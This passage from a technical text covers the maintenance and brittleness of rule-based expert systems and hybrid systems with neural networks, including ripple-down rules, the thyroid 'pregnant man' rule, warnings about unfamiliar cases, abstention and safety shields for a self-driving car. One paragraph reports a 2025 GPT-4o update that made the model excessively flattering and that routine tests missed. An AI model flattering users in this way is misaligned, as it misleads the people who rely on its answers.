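Bench-Capon and Coenen tested their maintenance tools on rules for compensation claims by employees of British Coal. In a typical year, the clerks handling these claims had to absorb as many as 100 changes, or about two a week. These included 10 to 20 court judgments against or involving the company and about 5 involving other employers. There were also up to 20 new regulations, 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 changes of company policy. Another 30 or so changes came from other sources, such as doctors accepting that a substance could cause dermatitis. The system was a test bed and is not an example of failure, but this rate of change shows how quickly a rule base could fail.

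Their pension example shows how a rule can become wrong without being edited. One British pension was open to people who had been over pensionable age (65 for men and 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. In 1991 an expert might have applied this as "men of 108 and over, and women of 103 and over". A year later, the same rule would have accepted a man who was only 64 in 1948, and no checker would have found an anomaly.

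Storing the latest permitted birth dates instead would remove the yearly error. But if Parliament changed the definition of pensionable age, nothing in the rule would show that it depended on that definition. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore recommend a rule base that mirrors the structure of its sources, with separate rules for separate provisions, so that when a provision changes, the maintainer can find the rules that depend on it. AWS's current product links rules to source documents, which makes the same kind of search possible.

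In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, a personal account, the early critic Leith (2010) argues that this misses the larger problem. Courts constantly reinterpret the law, so its meaning can change while its text stays the same. Bench-Capon and Coenen had answered a related objection by pointing out that clerks receive written guidance on interpretation, which engineers can encode separately. This answer is reasonable for routine claims, but somebody still has to notice when the guidance is out of date.

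### A new word can break an old rule

Edits to the vocabulary need as much care as edits to rules. In *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) work out which checks to repeat after each kind of change. Removing a rule can open a gap or leave other rules without a purpose, and adding one can also cause a contradiction. Adding a permitted value is usually harmless, unless a rule relies on the list of values to express "not".

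R4 in the repaired driving rules is such a rule. It makes the car go if there is a siren, the light is not red and the object is not a pedestrian. If the builder adds "cyclist" as a fourth kind of object and leaves R4 unchanged, the car will drive into a cyclist at a green or amber light when a siren sounds.

The search for gaps finds only one new problem, which is that no rule covers a cyclist at a green light with no siren. If the builder adds a stop rule for only that case, all the checks pass, but both dangerous cases remain. Bench-Capon and Coenen proposed a "jeopardy tool" that would list every rule a vocabulary change puts in doubt, and here that list would have included R4.

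### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules grew out of the trouble engineers and pathologists had maintaining GARVAN-ES1, which added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says that the system was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Compton and Jansen concluded that experts justify their decisions rather than report how they reached them, and that the justification is adequate in its context but can fail outside it. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, adds that a rule base may never stop changing, even in a stable field, and cites Compton's experience that there was always one more essential change.

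The method is therefore designed on the assumption that rules will be wrong, and it controls how people correct them. In Richards's example, a program has one rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and another that any other animal with black spots is a leopard. Neither rule can correctly identify a toad.

1. The toad croaks, so the program concludes "frog", although this animal also has black spots and short back legs.
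2. The expert rejects the answer and enters "toad".
3. The program retrieves the case that prompted the frog rule, and the expert chooses a feature that distinguishes the toad from that frog, such as its short back legs.
4. The program adds an exception to the frog rule: if the animal also has short back legs, it is a toad. The engine considers this exception only after the frog rule has fired.
5. The program stores the toad with the new rule. Later rules must not change the conclusion for this or any other stored case.

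In the basic version, which gives one conclusion per case, each change stays local. A case gets its answer from the last rule that fires for it, so an exception to the frog rule can affect only cases that previously got their answer from that rule. The only such stored case is the original frog, and its answer doesn't change because the expert has just chosen a feature for the exception that the frog doesn't have. The maintainer doesn't need to understand the other rules, which is what had become so difficult at Digital.

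*Experience with ripple-down rules* (Compton et al., 2006) reports that a pathology laboratory added more than 16,000 rules over 29 months, during which its systems interpreted about 6 million cases. That is roughly 550 rules a month, while XCON grew by an average of 74 a month. The comparison is loose, because XCON's maintainers also rewrote thousands of existing rules and its task was different. But the figures make it hard to argue that a rule base must become unmanageable once it has several thousand rules. They don't show how many of the interpretations were right.

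The method protects only the cases it has stored. The new rule will misclassify a frog with unusually short legs as a toad unless such a frog is already among the stored cases. Early rules also tend to be too general. In a version of the method that allows several conclusions, the spotted toad also triggers the leopard rule, so Richards has the expert add an exception there too. The rule then defines a leopard as an animal with black spots that doesn't have short back legs, which works for the animals seen so far but isn't how a zoologist would define one.

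Another weakness is repetition. In Richards's example, if the expert later decides that the single-conclusion version should also report whether each animal is a mammal or an amphibian, all five rules need exceptions, for a total of ten rules. The pure form of the method does not allow rules to be deleted or edited.

Outside changes are worse, because they can make the stored answers wrong. If a court reverses the rule on a type of injury, every correct new rule will conflict with the stored claims of that type until somebody relabels them. Bench-Capon and Coenen similarly thought that simply adding rules was unsuitable for regulations, because existing knowledge may become useless overnight.

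### What can change in a hybrid system

People still edit the rules of a hybrid system, and modern solvers make this easier to control than it was at Digital. An engineer can use a solver to find every environment in which the old and new rule bases give different conclusions. For the original and repaired driving rules, a reviewer only has to judge eight environments, which are the five conflicts and the three gaps. But the comparison misses the collision with the vehicle ahead, because it occurs under both versions.

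The same query works when somebody replaces the language model that writes the rules. Even if the new model words every rule differently, the solver can still find the cases where the meaning has changed. The models in Vernie and Grabmair's comparison disagreed often, so there may be many such cases.

If the language model instead judges facts while the system is running, there are no new rules to compare. For example, a filter may rely on a model to judge whether a request is harmful, and the next update can change that judgement. Tests can miss a change in a model's behaviour, as OpenAI found in April 2025, although with a chatbot and not a hybrid system. An update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that routine evaluations and small-scale trials with users had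 looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

A lower average error rate can also hide new mistakes in a perception network. Suppose the old version misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and the retrained one misses 100. The old version may have missed those 100 people too, in which case nobody is worse off, or it may have detected all of them, in which case all 100 misses are new. The error rates are the same either way, so a developer has to compare the two versions on each pedestrian to find out which happened.

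People can even change a concept's meaning on purpose, by relabelling the training data and retraining the network. Suppose the car's first network was trained on images in which people on electric scooters were labelled "pedestrian". The company that labels the images later makes the reasonable decision to move them to "vehicle", and the developer retrains the network. Someone on a scooter then crosses at a green light while a siren sounds. The old network would have reported "pedestrian" and R2 would have stopped the car, but the new one reports "vehicle", so R4 sends the car forward.

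The rules have not changed, and every proof about them is still correct. The network's measured accuracy may even have improved, because the test images have the new labels too. This is the same problem as with pensionable age, except that the definition is now in the training data, where the people who maintain the rules are unlikely to look.

The change can also happen by accident. If people train the network only on final answers, retraining it may produce a different reasoning shortcut that swaps two concepts the first run got right. It can also happen when nobody changes the system, for example when scooters become common in a city where the network had hardly seen any.

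### Do stored cases protect a network?

Stored cases are still useful, but they have to record the concepts as well as the action. Without a siren, the car stops for the scooter at a green light under both versions of the network, because of R2 in the first and R7 in the second. The change can therefore be detected only if the stored case includes "pedestrian" as well as "stop", and someone then has to decide whether to change the rules or the labels.

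They can't give the guarantee they gave in a rule base. An exception to the frog rule leaves all other animals alone, but a network has no such boundary, since many different inputs depend on the same weights. The small network from the discussion of proofs, which reports "pedestrian" if *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive, shows what can happen. For both images below, *h*₁ is 0.5, while *h*₂ is the amount by which the first pixel is brighter than the second. Suppose retraining changes the output to *h*₁ − 4*h*₂:

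| Image | Old *y* | New *y* | New report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.5 (stored) | 0.5 | 0.5 | pedestrian |
| *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.4 (not stored) | 0.3 | −0.3 | no pedestrian |

The stored image gives the same output as before, so the regression test passes. But changing this one weight affects the output for every image whose first pixel is brighter than its second, and an ordinary training run changes far more than one weight.

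The stored cases are good for catching the return of old mistakes, because each is a case that the program once got wrong. But even 16,000 of them, one for each of the laboratory's rules, wouldn't reliably show how often new mistakes occur, because they aren't a random sample. If they were, finding no change in any of them would suggest that fewer than about 1 case in 5,000 had changed. A developer needs a separate random sample to make that kind of estimate.

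Training on the stored cases makes them even weaker as tests. In a rule base, the same case could prompt a correction and later test it. But a network can learn to answer the stored images correctly without getting similar images right, so success on them is little evidence of how it handles others. It makes sense to train on some past failures and keep others for testing.

Another approach is to freeze the network and put corrections in exception rules on top of it. This restores the old protection, because new exceptions don't change the network's outputs. But an exception can use only the facts available to the rules. If the network produces the same output for a scooter rider and an empty road, no exception can tell them apart without another sensor. And if somebody later retrains the network, the concepts that the exceptions depend on may change.

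### Reusing a proof after retraining

Proofs can be more useful than stored cases after retraining because they cover whole regions of inputs. In the small network, the old proof covered all images with both pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. If a verifier repeats the calculation with the new weight, the lower limit for *y* falls from 0.1 to −0.5, so the proof fails. An exact solver would find a counterexample such as the second image in the table.

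In Daggitt and colleagues' two-part argument, however, retraining affects only the part about the network itself. For the antibiotic device, the Rocq proof would remain valid, but Marabou would have to check the new network. Vehicle's fingerprint of the network file makes this check harder to skip.

The same division shows what to repeat in the car's safety argument, which covered the rules (line 1), the network's reports on a stated set of images (line 2) and the surrounding system (line 3):

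| Change | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a rule | repeat | keep | keep |
| Someone retrains the network | keep | repeat | keep |
| Someone replaces the camera | keep | keep | repeat |
| Traffic or weather changes | keep | keep | repeat |

This works only while the property and the set of images stay the same. If the new camera's images fall outside the set, the developer has to enlarge the set and prove line 2 again. If the meaning of "pedestrian" changes, line 2 has to use the new meaning, and somebody has to check that the property still protects the people it was meant to protect.

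Small changes to a network may not even require another run of the solver. The old proof showed that *y* is at least 0.1 throughout the region. There, *h*₁ is at most 0.7 and *h*₂ at most 0.2. If retraining changes each of the two output weights by at most *ε* and leaves the rest alone, *y* can change by no more than

0.7*ε* + 0.2*ε* = 0.9*ε*.

As long as *ε* is below about 0.11, *y* stays positive and the old result still covers every image in the region. In a deep network, a change in an early layer affects all the later ones, so a cautious upper bound on the total change can quickly exceed the margin. If the developer retrains from scratch, the new weights may be nothing like the old ones, and the old result can't be reused this way.

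## Why did tested systems fail on unusual cases, and can a hybrid system know its limits?

A system can fail even if nobody has edited its rules or retrained its network, because sooner or later it receives a case its builders didn't anticipate. Most expert systems answered such cases as confidently as ordinary ones, a weakness researchers called brittleness. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) points out that an expert system may outperform a trainee, but the trainee will notice when a problem is beyond them. Testing didn't remove this weakness. A good test result means that errors will be rare, but it doesn't show what they will be, when they will happen or how much harm they will do.

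Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that a system's rules often didn't specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms. It therefore couldn't work out that a familiar set of symptoms might have an unfamiliar cause.

### The pregnant man

The standard example of brittleness is a program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because nobody included the fact that only women can be. Compton and colleagues call the story "apocryphal?", but a real set of rules shows how a very similar error could occur.

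UCI, a university archive of machine-learning data, keeps *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a file of rules for thyroid tests, with 9,172 patient records from the Garvan Institute in Sydney. GARVAN-ES1, the program whose maintenance led to ripple-down rules, also dealt with thyroid tests. Rule 1300 in the file searches the doctor's note for "preg", "toxemia" or "natal" and marks the patient as pregnant if it finds any of them, without checking the patient's sex.

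The mark changes the diagnosis when, for example, a patient has a high level of the thyroid hormone T3, a low level of thyroxine and very little of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Under rule 46000, the system reports signs of toxicosis, an overactive thyroid, unless the patient is pregnant or takes antithyroid drugs. For a pregnant patient, rule 47200 makes it report that these results fit an increase in binding protein, which is normal in pregnancy. A man whose note read "wife pregnant" would get this harmless explanation, and so would a woman whose note read "not pregnant".

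The builders knew about both problems. Rule 2000 looks for "hypothyroid" but makes an exception for "not hypothyroid". Rule 10220 assumes that patients of a certain age from one source are pregnant, but it excludes men. Nobody had added either precaution to Rule 1300. The file doesn't show that any patient received a wrong diagnosis this way.

A rule checker would find other faults in the file. Rule 11400 appears twice, with the same conditions and diagnosis. Part of Rule 10550 requires one measurement to be both missing and normal, which is impossible. The duplicate is harmless, and so is the impossible condition, because Rule 10540 already covers the case it was probably meant for. Rule 1300 is more dangerous, but its form is correct, so a checker would find it only if "male" and "pregnant" were declared to exclude each other.

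Five other rules carry the comment "possibly wrong see ken". The engine skips comments, so the diagnoses these rules produce are worded just like the others.

### Why a search for gaps could not cure it

Rule 1300 leaves no gap, because the rules reach a diagnosis whether or not the patient is pregnant. Compton and colleagues consider completeness checks not very useful in practice even for real gaps, because there are far too many combinations of attribute values. Their thyroid data have 32 attributes. If each could only be low, normal or high, there would be 3^32, or about 1.9 × 10^15, combinations, but the large study described below used only 21,822 cases.

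Most of those combinations will never occur, which may also explain why delivered systems with many anomalies worked well enough. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* discusses the five systems that Preece and Shinghal checked, and suggests that daily use never exercised the faulty logic.

Having an expert fill in the missing combinations that a checker reports can make a system worse. In Compton and colleagues' experience, experts start to speculate when they are asked about data they have never seen. Before the gap is filled, the program gives no answer and a doctor looks at the case. Afterwards, the program gives the expert's guess, with nothing to distinguish it from a rule based on hundreds of patients.

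One proposal was to give programs more general knowledge. CYC, a project associated with Douglas Lenat, aimed to build a rule base of common sense that specialised systems could fall back on. It was meant to prevent errors like the pregnant man, where a fact everyone knows would have led to the right answer. It was less useful when the missing knowledge was specialised, such as what several borderline thyroid results mean together.

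Another proposal was to reason from first principles. Bobrow and colleagues describe Sophie, which diagnosed devices by working out how they behave. It could in principle handle faults nobody had listed, but such systems were usually too slow for large practical problems.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Compton and colleagues tried a more modest approach they called prudence, in which the program answers every case but warns the user when a case differs from those it has handled before. They built it on ripple-down rules, where adding a rule doesn't change how the rule base processes stored cases.

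For each path through the rules, the program stores every value it has seen for each attribute, including attributes that no rule on the path mentions. For numbers it stores only the lowest and the highest. Suppose that everyone who has reached "increased binding protein" through the pregnancy rule was female and between 19 and 41 years old. The man with the pregnant wife arrives on the same path:

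1. The program compares his values with the stored ones and finds that "male" is new.
2. It gives its usual diagnosis with a warning.
3. If the expert rejects the diagnosis, they add an exception, and the new rule starts its own record from this patient.
4. If the expert accepts it, the program adds "male" to the permitted values.

The warning requires no knowledge about pregnancy, but it depends on the expert paying attention. If the expert accepts the wrong diagnosis, the next man on that path won't trigger a warning for his sex.

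In the first study, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every error it made, but it also gave needless warnings in about 40% of cases. The 1996 study was larger and replaced the human expert with a simulated one. This was a program whose rules a learning algorithm had produced from the same kind of data. The system being built began with no rules and gained one whenever an error was corrected. Besides the thyroid cases, the team used chess endgames and finished games of tic-tac-toe.

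| Data | Errors with no warning | Undetected errors, as a share of all cases | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 8% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Thyroid, only flagged errors corrected | 14% | 0.4% | about 15% |
| Chess, every error corrected | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe, every error corrected | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

The second row is the most realistic, because the other rows assume that somebody also corrected the errors that came without a warning, which in practice would mean checking every answer. The result is still good. The system was wrong in 2.8% of the thyroid cases, and a person who checked only the flagged cases, about 17% of the total, would have found 86% of the errors. Checking the same number of cases at random would have found about 17% of the errors.

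An "error" here means a disagreement with GARVAN-ES1, though, because that program supplied the reference answers for the thyroid cases. If GARVAN-ES1 had treated a man as pregnant, the study would have counted that as correct.

Compton and colleagues examined the 47 thyroid errors that came without a warning when every error was corrected. Nearly all involved patients whose results were almost normal. One slightly abnormal result doesn't change the conclusion "normal", but several together may. If earlier patients on the same path each had one slightly high result, those values are already on record. A patient with all of them at once has no new value, so the system gives no warning. Tic-tac-toe is harder still, because what an X in one square means depends entirely on the other squares.

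Storing combinations would help, but 32 attributes make 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, and more combinations also mean more false alarms. Simple counting shows why false alarms are common. If *n* cases have followed a path in random order, the next one sets a new highest or lowest value for a given measurement with probability

2/(*n* + 1),

by the same ordering argument that conformal bounds use. With 30 unrelated measurements, the chance of at least one warning is about 45% after 99 cases and 6% after 999. Warnings therefore concentrate on rarely used rules, which is where they are most needed. But a system that records many irrelevant measurements will give many warnings. This is how Compton and colleagues explain the 40% in the first study. They put its perfect detection down to the human expert's better rules, although the extra measurements may have helped too, by giving each wrong case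 more chances to look unusual.

The expert in the first study found most of the false alarms easy to dismiss. For example, a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone is a sign of hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet seen is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to suppress such warnings but had not tested it. Compton writes in *Paul Compton's home page*, last updated in December 2024, that current research still aims to develop rules that recognise cases outside their competence, now in combination with machine learning.

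### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a network

A hybrid system could use prudence on its rules without changes, but this wouldn't catch mistakes in perception. If the network outputs "none" when a pedestrian is present at a green light, the rules receive "green, none, no siren". That is one of the most familiar combinations, so the warning has to come from checking the network's input.

The network's own confidence is a poor warning, because it usually measures only how one answer compares with the others. A typical network gives each concept a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

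*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all the concepts *j*).

Suppose a fallen tree scores 1 for "none", −4 for "vehicle" and −5 for "pedestrian". "None" then gets a probability of 99%. Adding 100 to all three scores gives the same 99%, because only the differences between the scores matter. The tree has to receive one of the three labels, and the formula has no output to indicate that it fits none of them.

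Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs therefore compare the new image with the training images, often by measuring a distance in the network's internal representation, and warn when the difference exceeds a threshold. This resembles prudence but gives the expert less information. A pathologist can immediately judge a warning such as "first male on this path", but not a distance of 7.3.

False alarms also matter more when the event is rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these scenes while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Then only about one warning in 110 is real. In the thyroid study about one in seven was real, because errors were much more common and the system was still learning. A laboratory can set flagged reports aside for the pathologist, but a car that brakes at every warning would brake needlessly about 100 times in 10,000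 scenes.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. A network that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" through a reasoning shortcut misreads ordinary scenes, and those scenes contain nothing unfamiliar for a detector to flag.

### When the system declines to answer

Once a system has a warning, it can withhold its answer, which researchers call abstention. Expert systems already did this in a limited way. A dozen of the thyroid rules lead to the comment "Discordant thyroid function tests" for results that don't fit together. Another rule recalculates one value from two others and reports a mismatch of more than 5%, which can reveal a wrong input fact. But these rules cover only the kinds of oddity their author thought of. Pride, a Xerox program for designing the paper path in copiers, made its limits more explicit. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge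 would always be missing, so when its stored advice didn't lead to an acceptable design, the program prompted the engineer for input.

Zheng and colleagues want a written contract for every network that supplies facts, and they want each report to include its evidence and uncertainty. If the contract's conditions don't hold, the network should output "unknown".

The rules then have to handle "unknown" safely, and the repaired driving rules don't. Because "unknown" is not "pedestrian", R4 sends the car forward when a siren sounds at a green or amber light, as it did with the new value "cyclist". A search for gaps would miss this again, but a solver query for "unknown" together with "go" would find it, so the old checks help make abstention work.

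Abstaining can also block correct approvals. An and colleagues required three translations of a chatbot's answer to agree, which is a form of abstention because the system withholds approval when they differ. More than a third of the wrong approvals remained, and the system lost nearly half of the correct ones. These figures can't be compared directly with the thyroid results because the tasks differ, but they show that newer methods still involve a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

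### How a shield is built

A shield doesn't try to recognise unusual cases. It blocks forbidden actions whatever the reason for them. Renkhoff and colleagues describe shields that a program generates from a safety property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold. For the car, the property could be

always ¬(pedestrian on the crossing ∧ car on the crossing).

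The builder also needs a model of how the car moves. Suppose the road is divided into cells and the car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the car can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves forward at its new speed. A pedestrian is standing on the crossing, and there are *d* free cells between the car and the crossing.

The program starts with all combinations of distance and speed and removes those from which no action is safe:

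1. With no free cells at speed 2 or 3, or one free cell at speed 3, even braking takes the car onto the crossing. The program removes these three combinations.
2. With two free cells at speed 3, braking leads to no free cells at speed 2, which is already gone. The program removes this combination too.
3. Every remaining combination has at least one action that leads to another remaining combination, so the program stops.

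The remaining combinations are those with *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, where *v* is the speed. At speed 3, for example, the car needs at least three free cells. The shield permits only actions that keep the car within this set. If the car has five free cells at speed 2, speeding up would leave it two free cells at speed 3, so the shield blocks that action but lets the car keep its speed.

Renkhoff and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can come after the network and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one that changes as little as possible, which in this example means "keep speed" instead of "speed up". Or it can come before the network and offer it only safe actions. Either way, a car that starts within the set never reaches the occupied crossing, whatever the network chooses. This guarantee is much stronger than any test of the network could give, and it covers situations nobody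 had thought of, as long as the model describes them.

### Where a shield fails

The guarantee applies to the distance and the pedestrian as reported to the shield. If the perception network misses the pedestrian, the shield lets the car speed up. A smaller error can also put the car on the crossing. Suppose the car is at speed 3 with two free cells before the crossing, but the network reports three. The shield classifies this as safe and makes the car brake. The car brakes as hard as it can at every step, but it moves two cells, then one more, and ends up on the crossing.

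A shield can also fail even when every reported fact is true. On a wet road, lowering the speed by one might take two steps instead of one. A car at speed 3 then covers 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 cells before it stops, but the shield required only three. The builder can assume a wet road at all times, but then the car will approach every occupied crossing very slowly even in dry weather.

The model must also include assumptions about what pedestrians can do. The calculation assumed that the pedestrian was already on the crossing. If pedestrians could step out at any moment, the car could keep the property only by never entering a crossing. A useful shield needs a weaker assumption than the calculation's, such as that people become visible several steps before they reach the road. A child who runs out from between parked cars breaks that assumption, and the car may then be in one of the combinations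 in which no action is safe.

Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a shield with a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that takes over from the learned one when the monitor detects a problem. They propose using tests to find out how the learned part fails and to set the monitor's thresholds, so the monitor can still miss failures or raise false alarms. The system also needs a response that is safe in an unfamiliar situation. Stopping is usually safe in front of a crossing but may not be in the fast lane of a motorway.

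### Do large networks have the missing common sense?

In one respect, the problem CYC was meant to solve has become much smaller. A current language model that reads "wife pregnant" in a man's note is very unlikely to conclude that the man is pregnant, even without a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues also credit large vision models with recognising intentions and context as well as objects. A network that recognises a fallen tree as an obstacle can help a car whose designers did not anticipate fallen trees, provided the car's rules have a term for obstacles.

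The remaining failures are harder to locate in advance. Rule 1300 treats every man whose note contains "preg" the same way. Once somebody suspects the error, a solver can find every affected combination, and adding one condition fixes the error. A language model, however, might read a thousand such notes correctly and misread one with odd wording or an unusual abbreviation, and there is no line of text to correct. The conditions missing from Xie and Du's mostly correct clinical rules were failures of this sort.

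This contrast is only partial, because expert systems also surprised their users, and Compton and colleagues complained that nobody knew when the remaining errors would occur. For an ordinary diagnosis, a language model that errs less often may well be the better choice even if its errors are harder to foresee. For a safety property, a rule base has a major advantage because people can search it for every input that leads to the forbidden outcome, which they can't yet do for a large network.

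A language model's common sense can still help before the system is in use. Checkers needed declarations such as "no patient is both male and pregnant", and the battery experts in the Savoie study supplied very few. Zheng and colleagues suggest that large models can point out missing assumptions and inconsistencies, as long as something other than the model checks the result. A model could propose hundreds of such declarations for the thyroid rules in minutes. A pathologist would then remove the wrong ones, and a solver would trace the rest to rules like Rule 1300.
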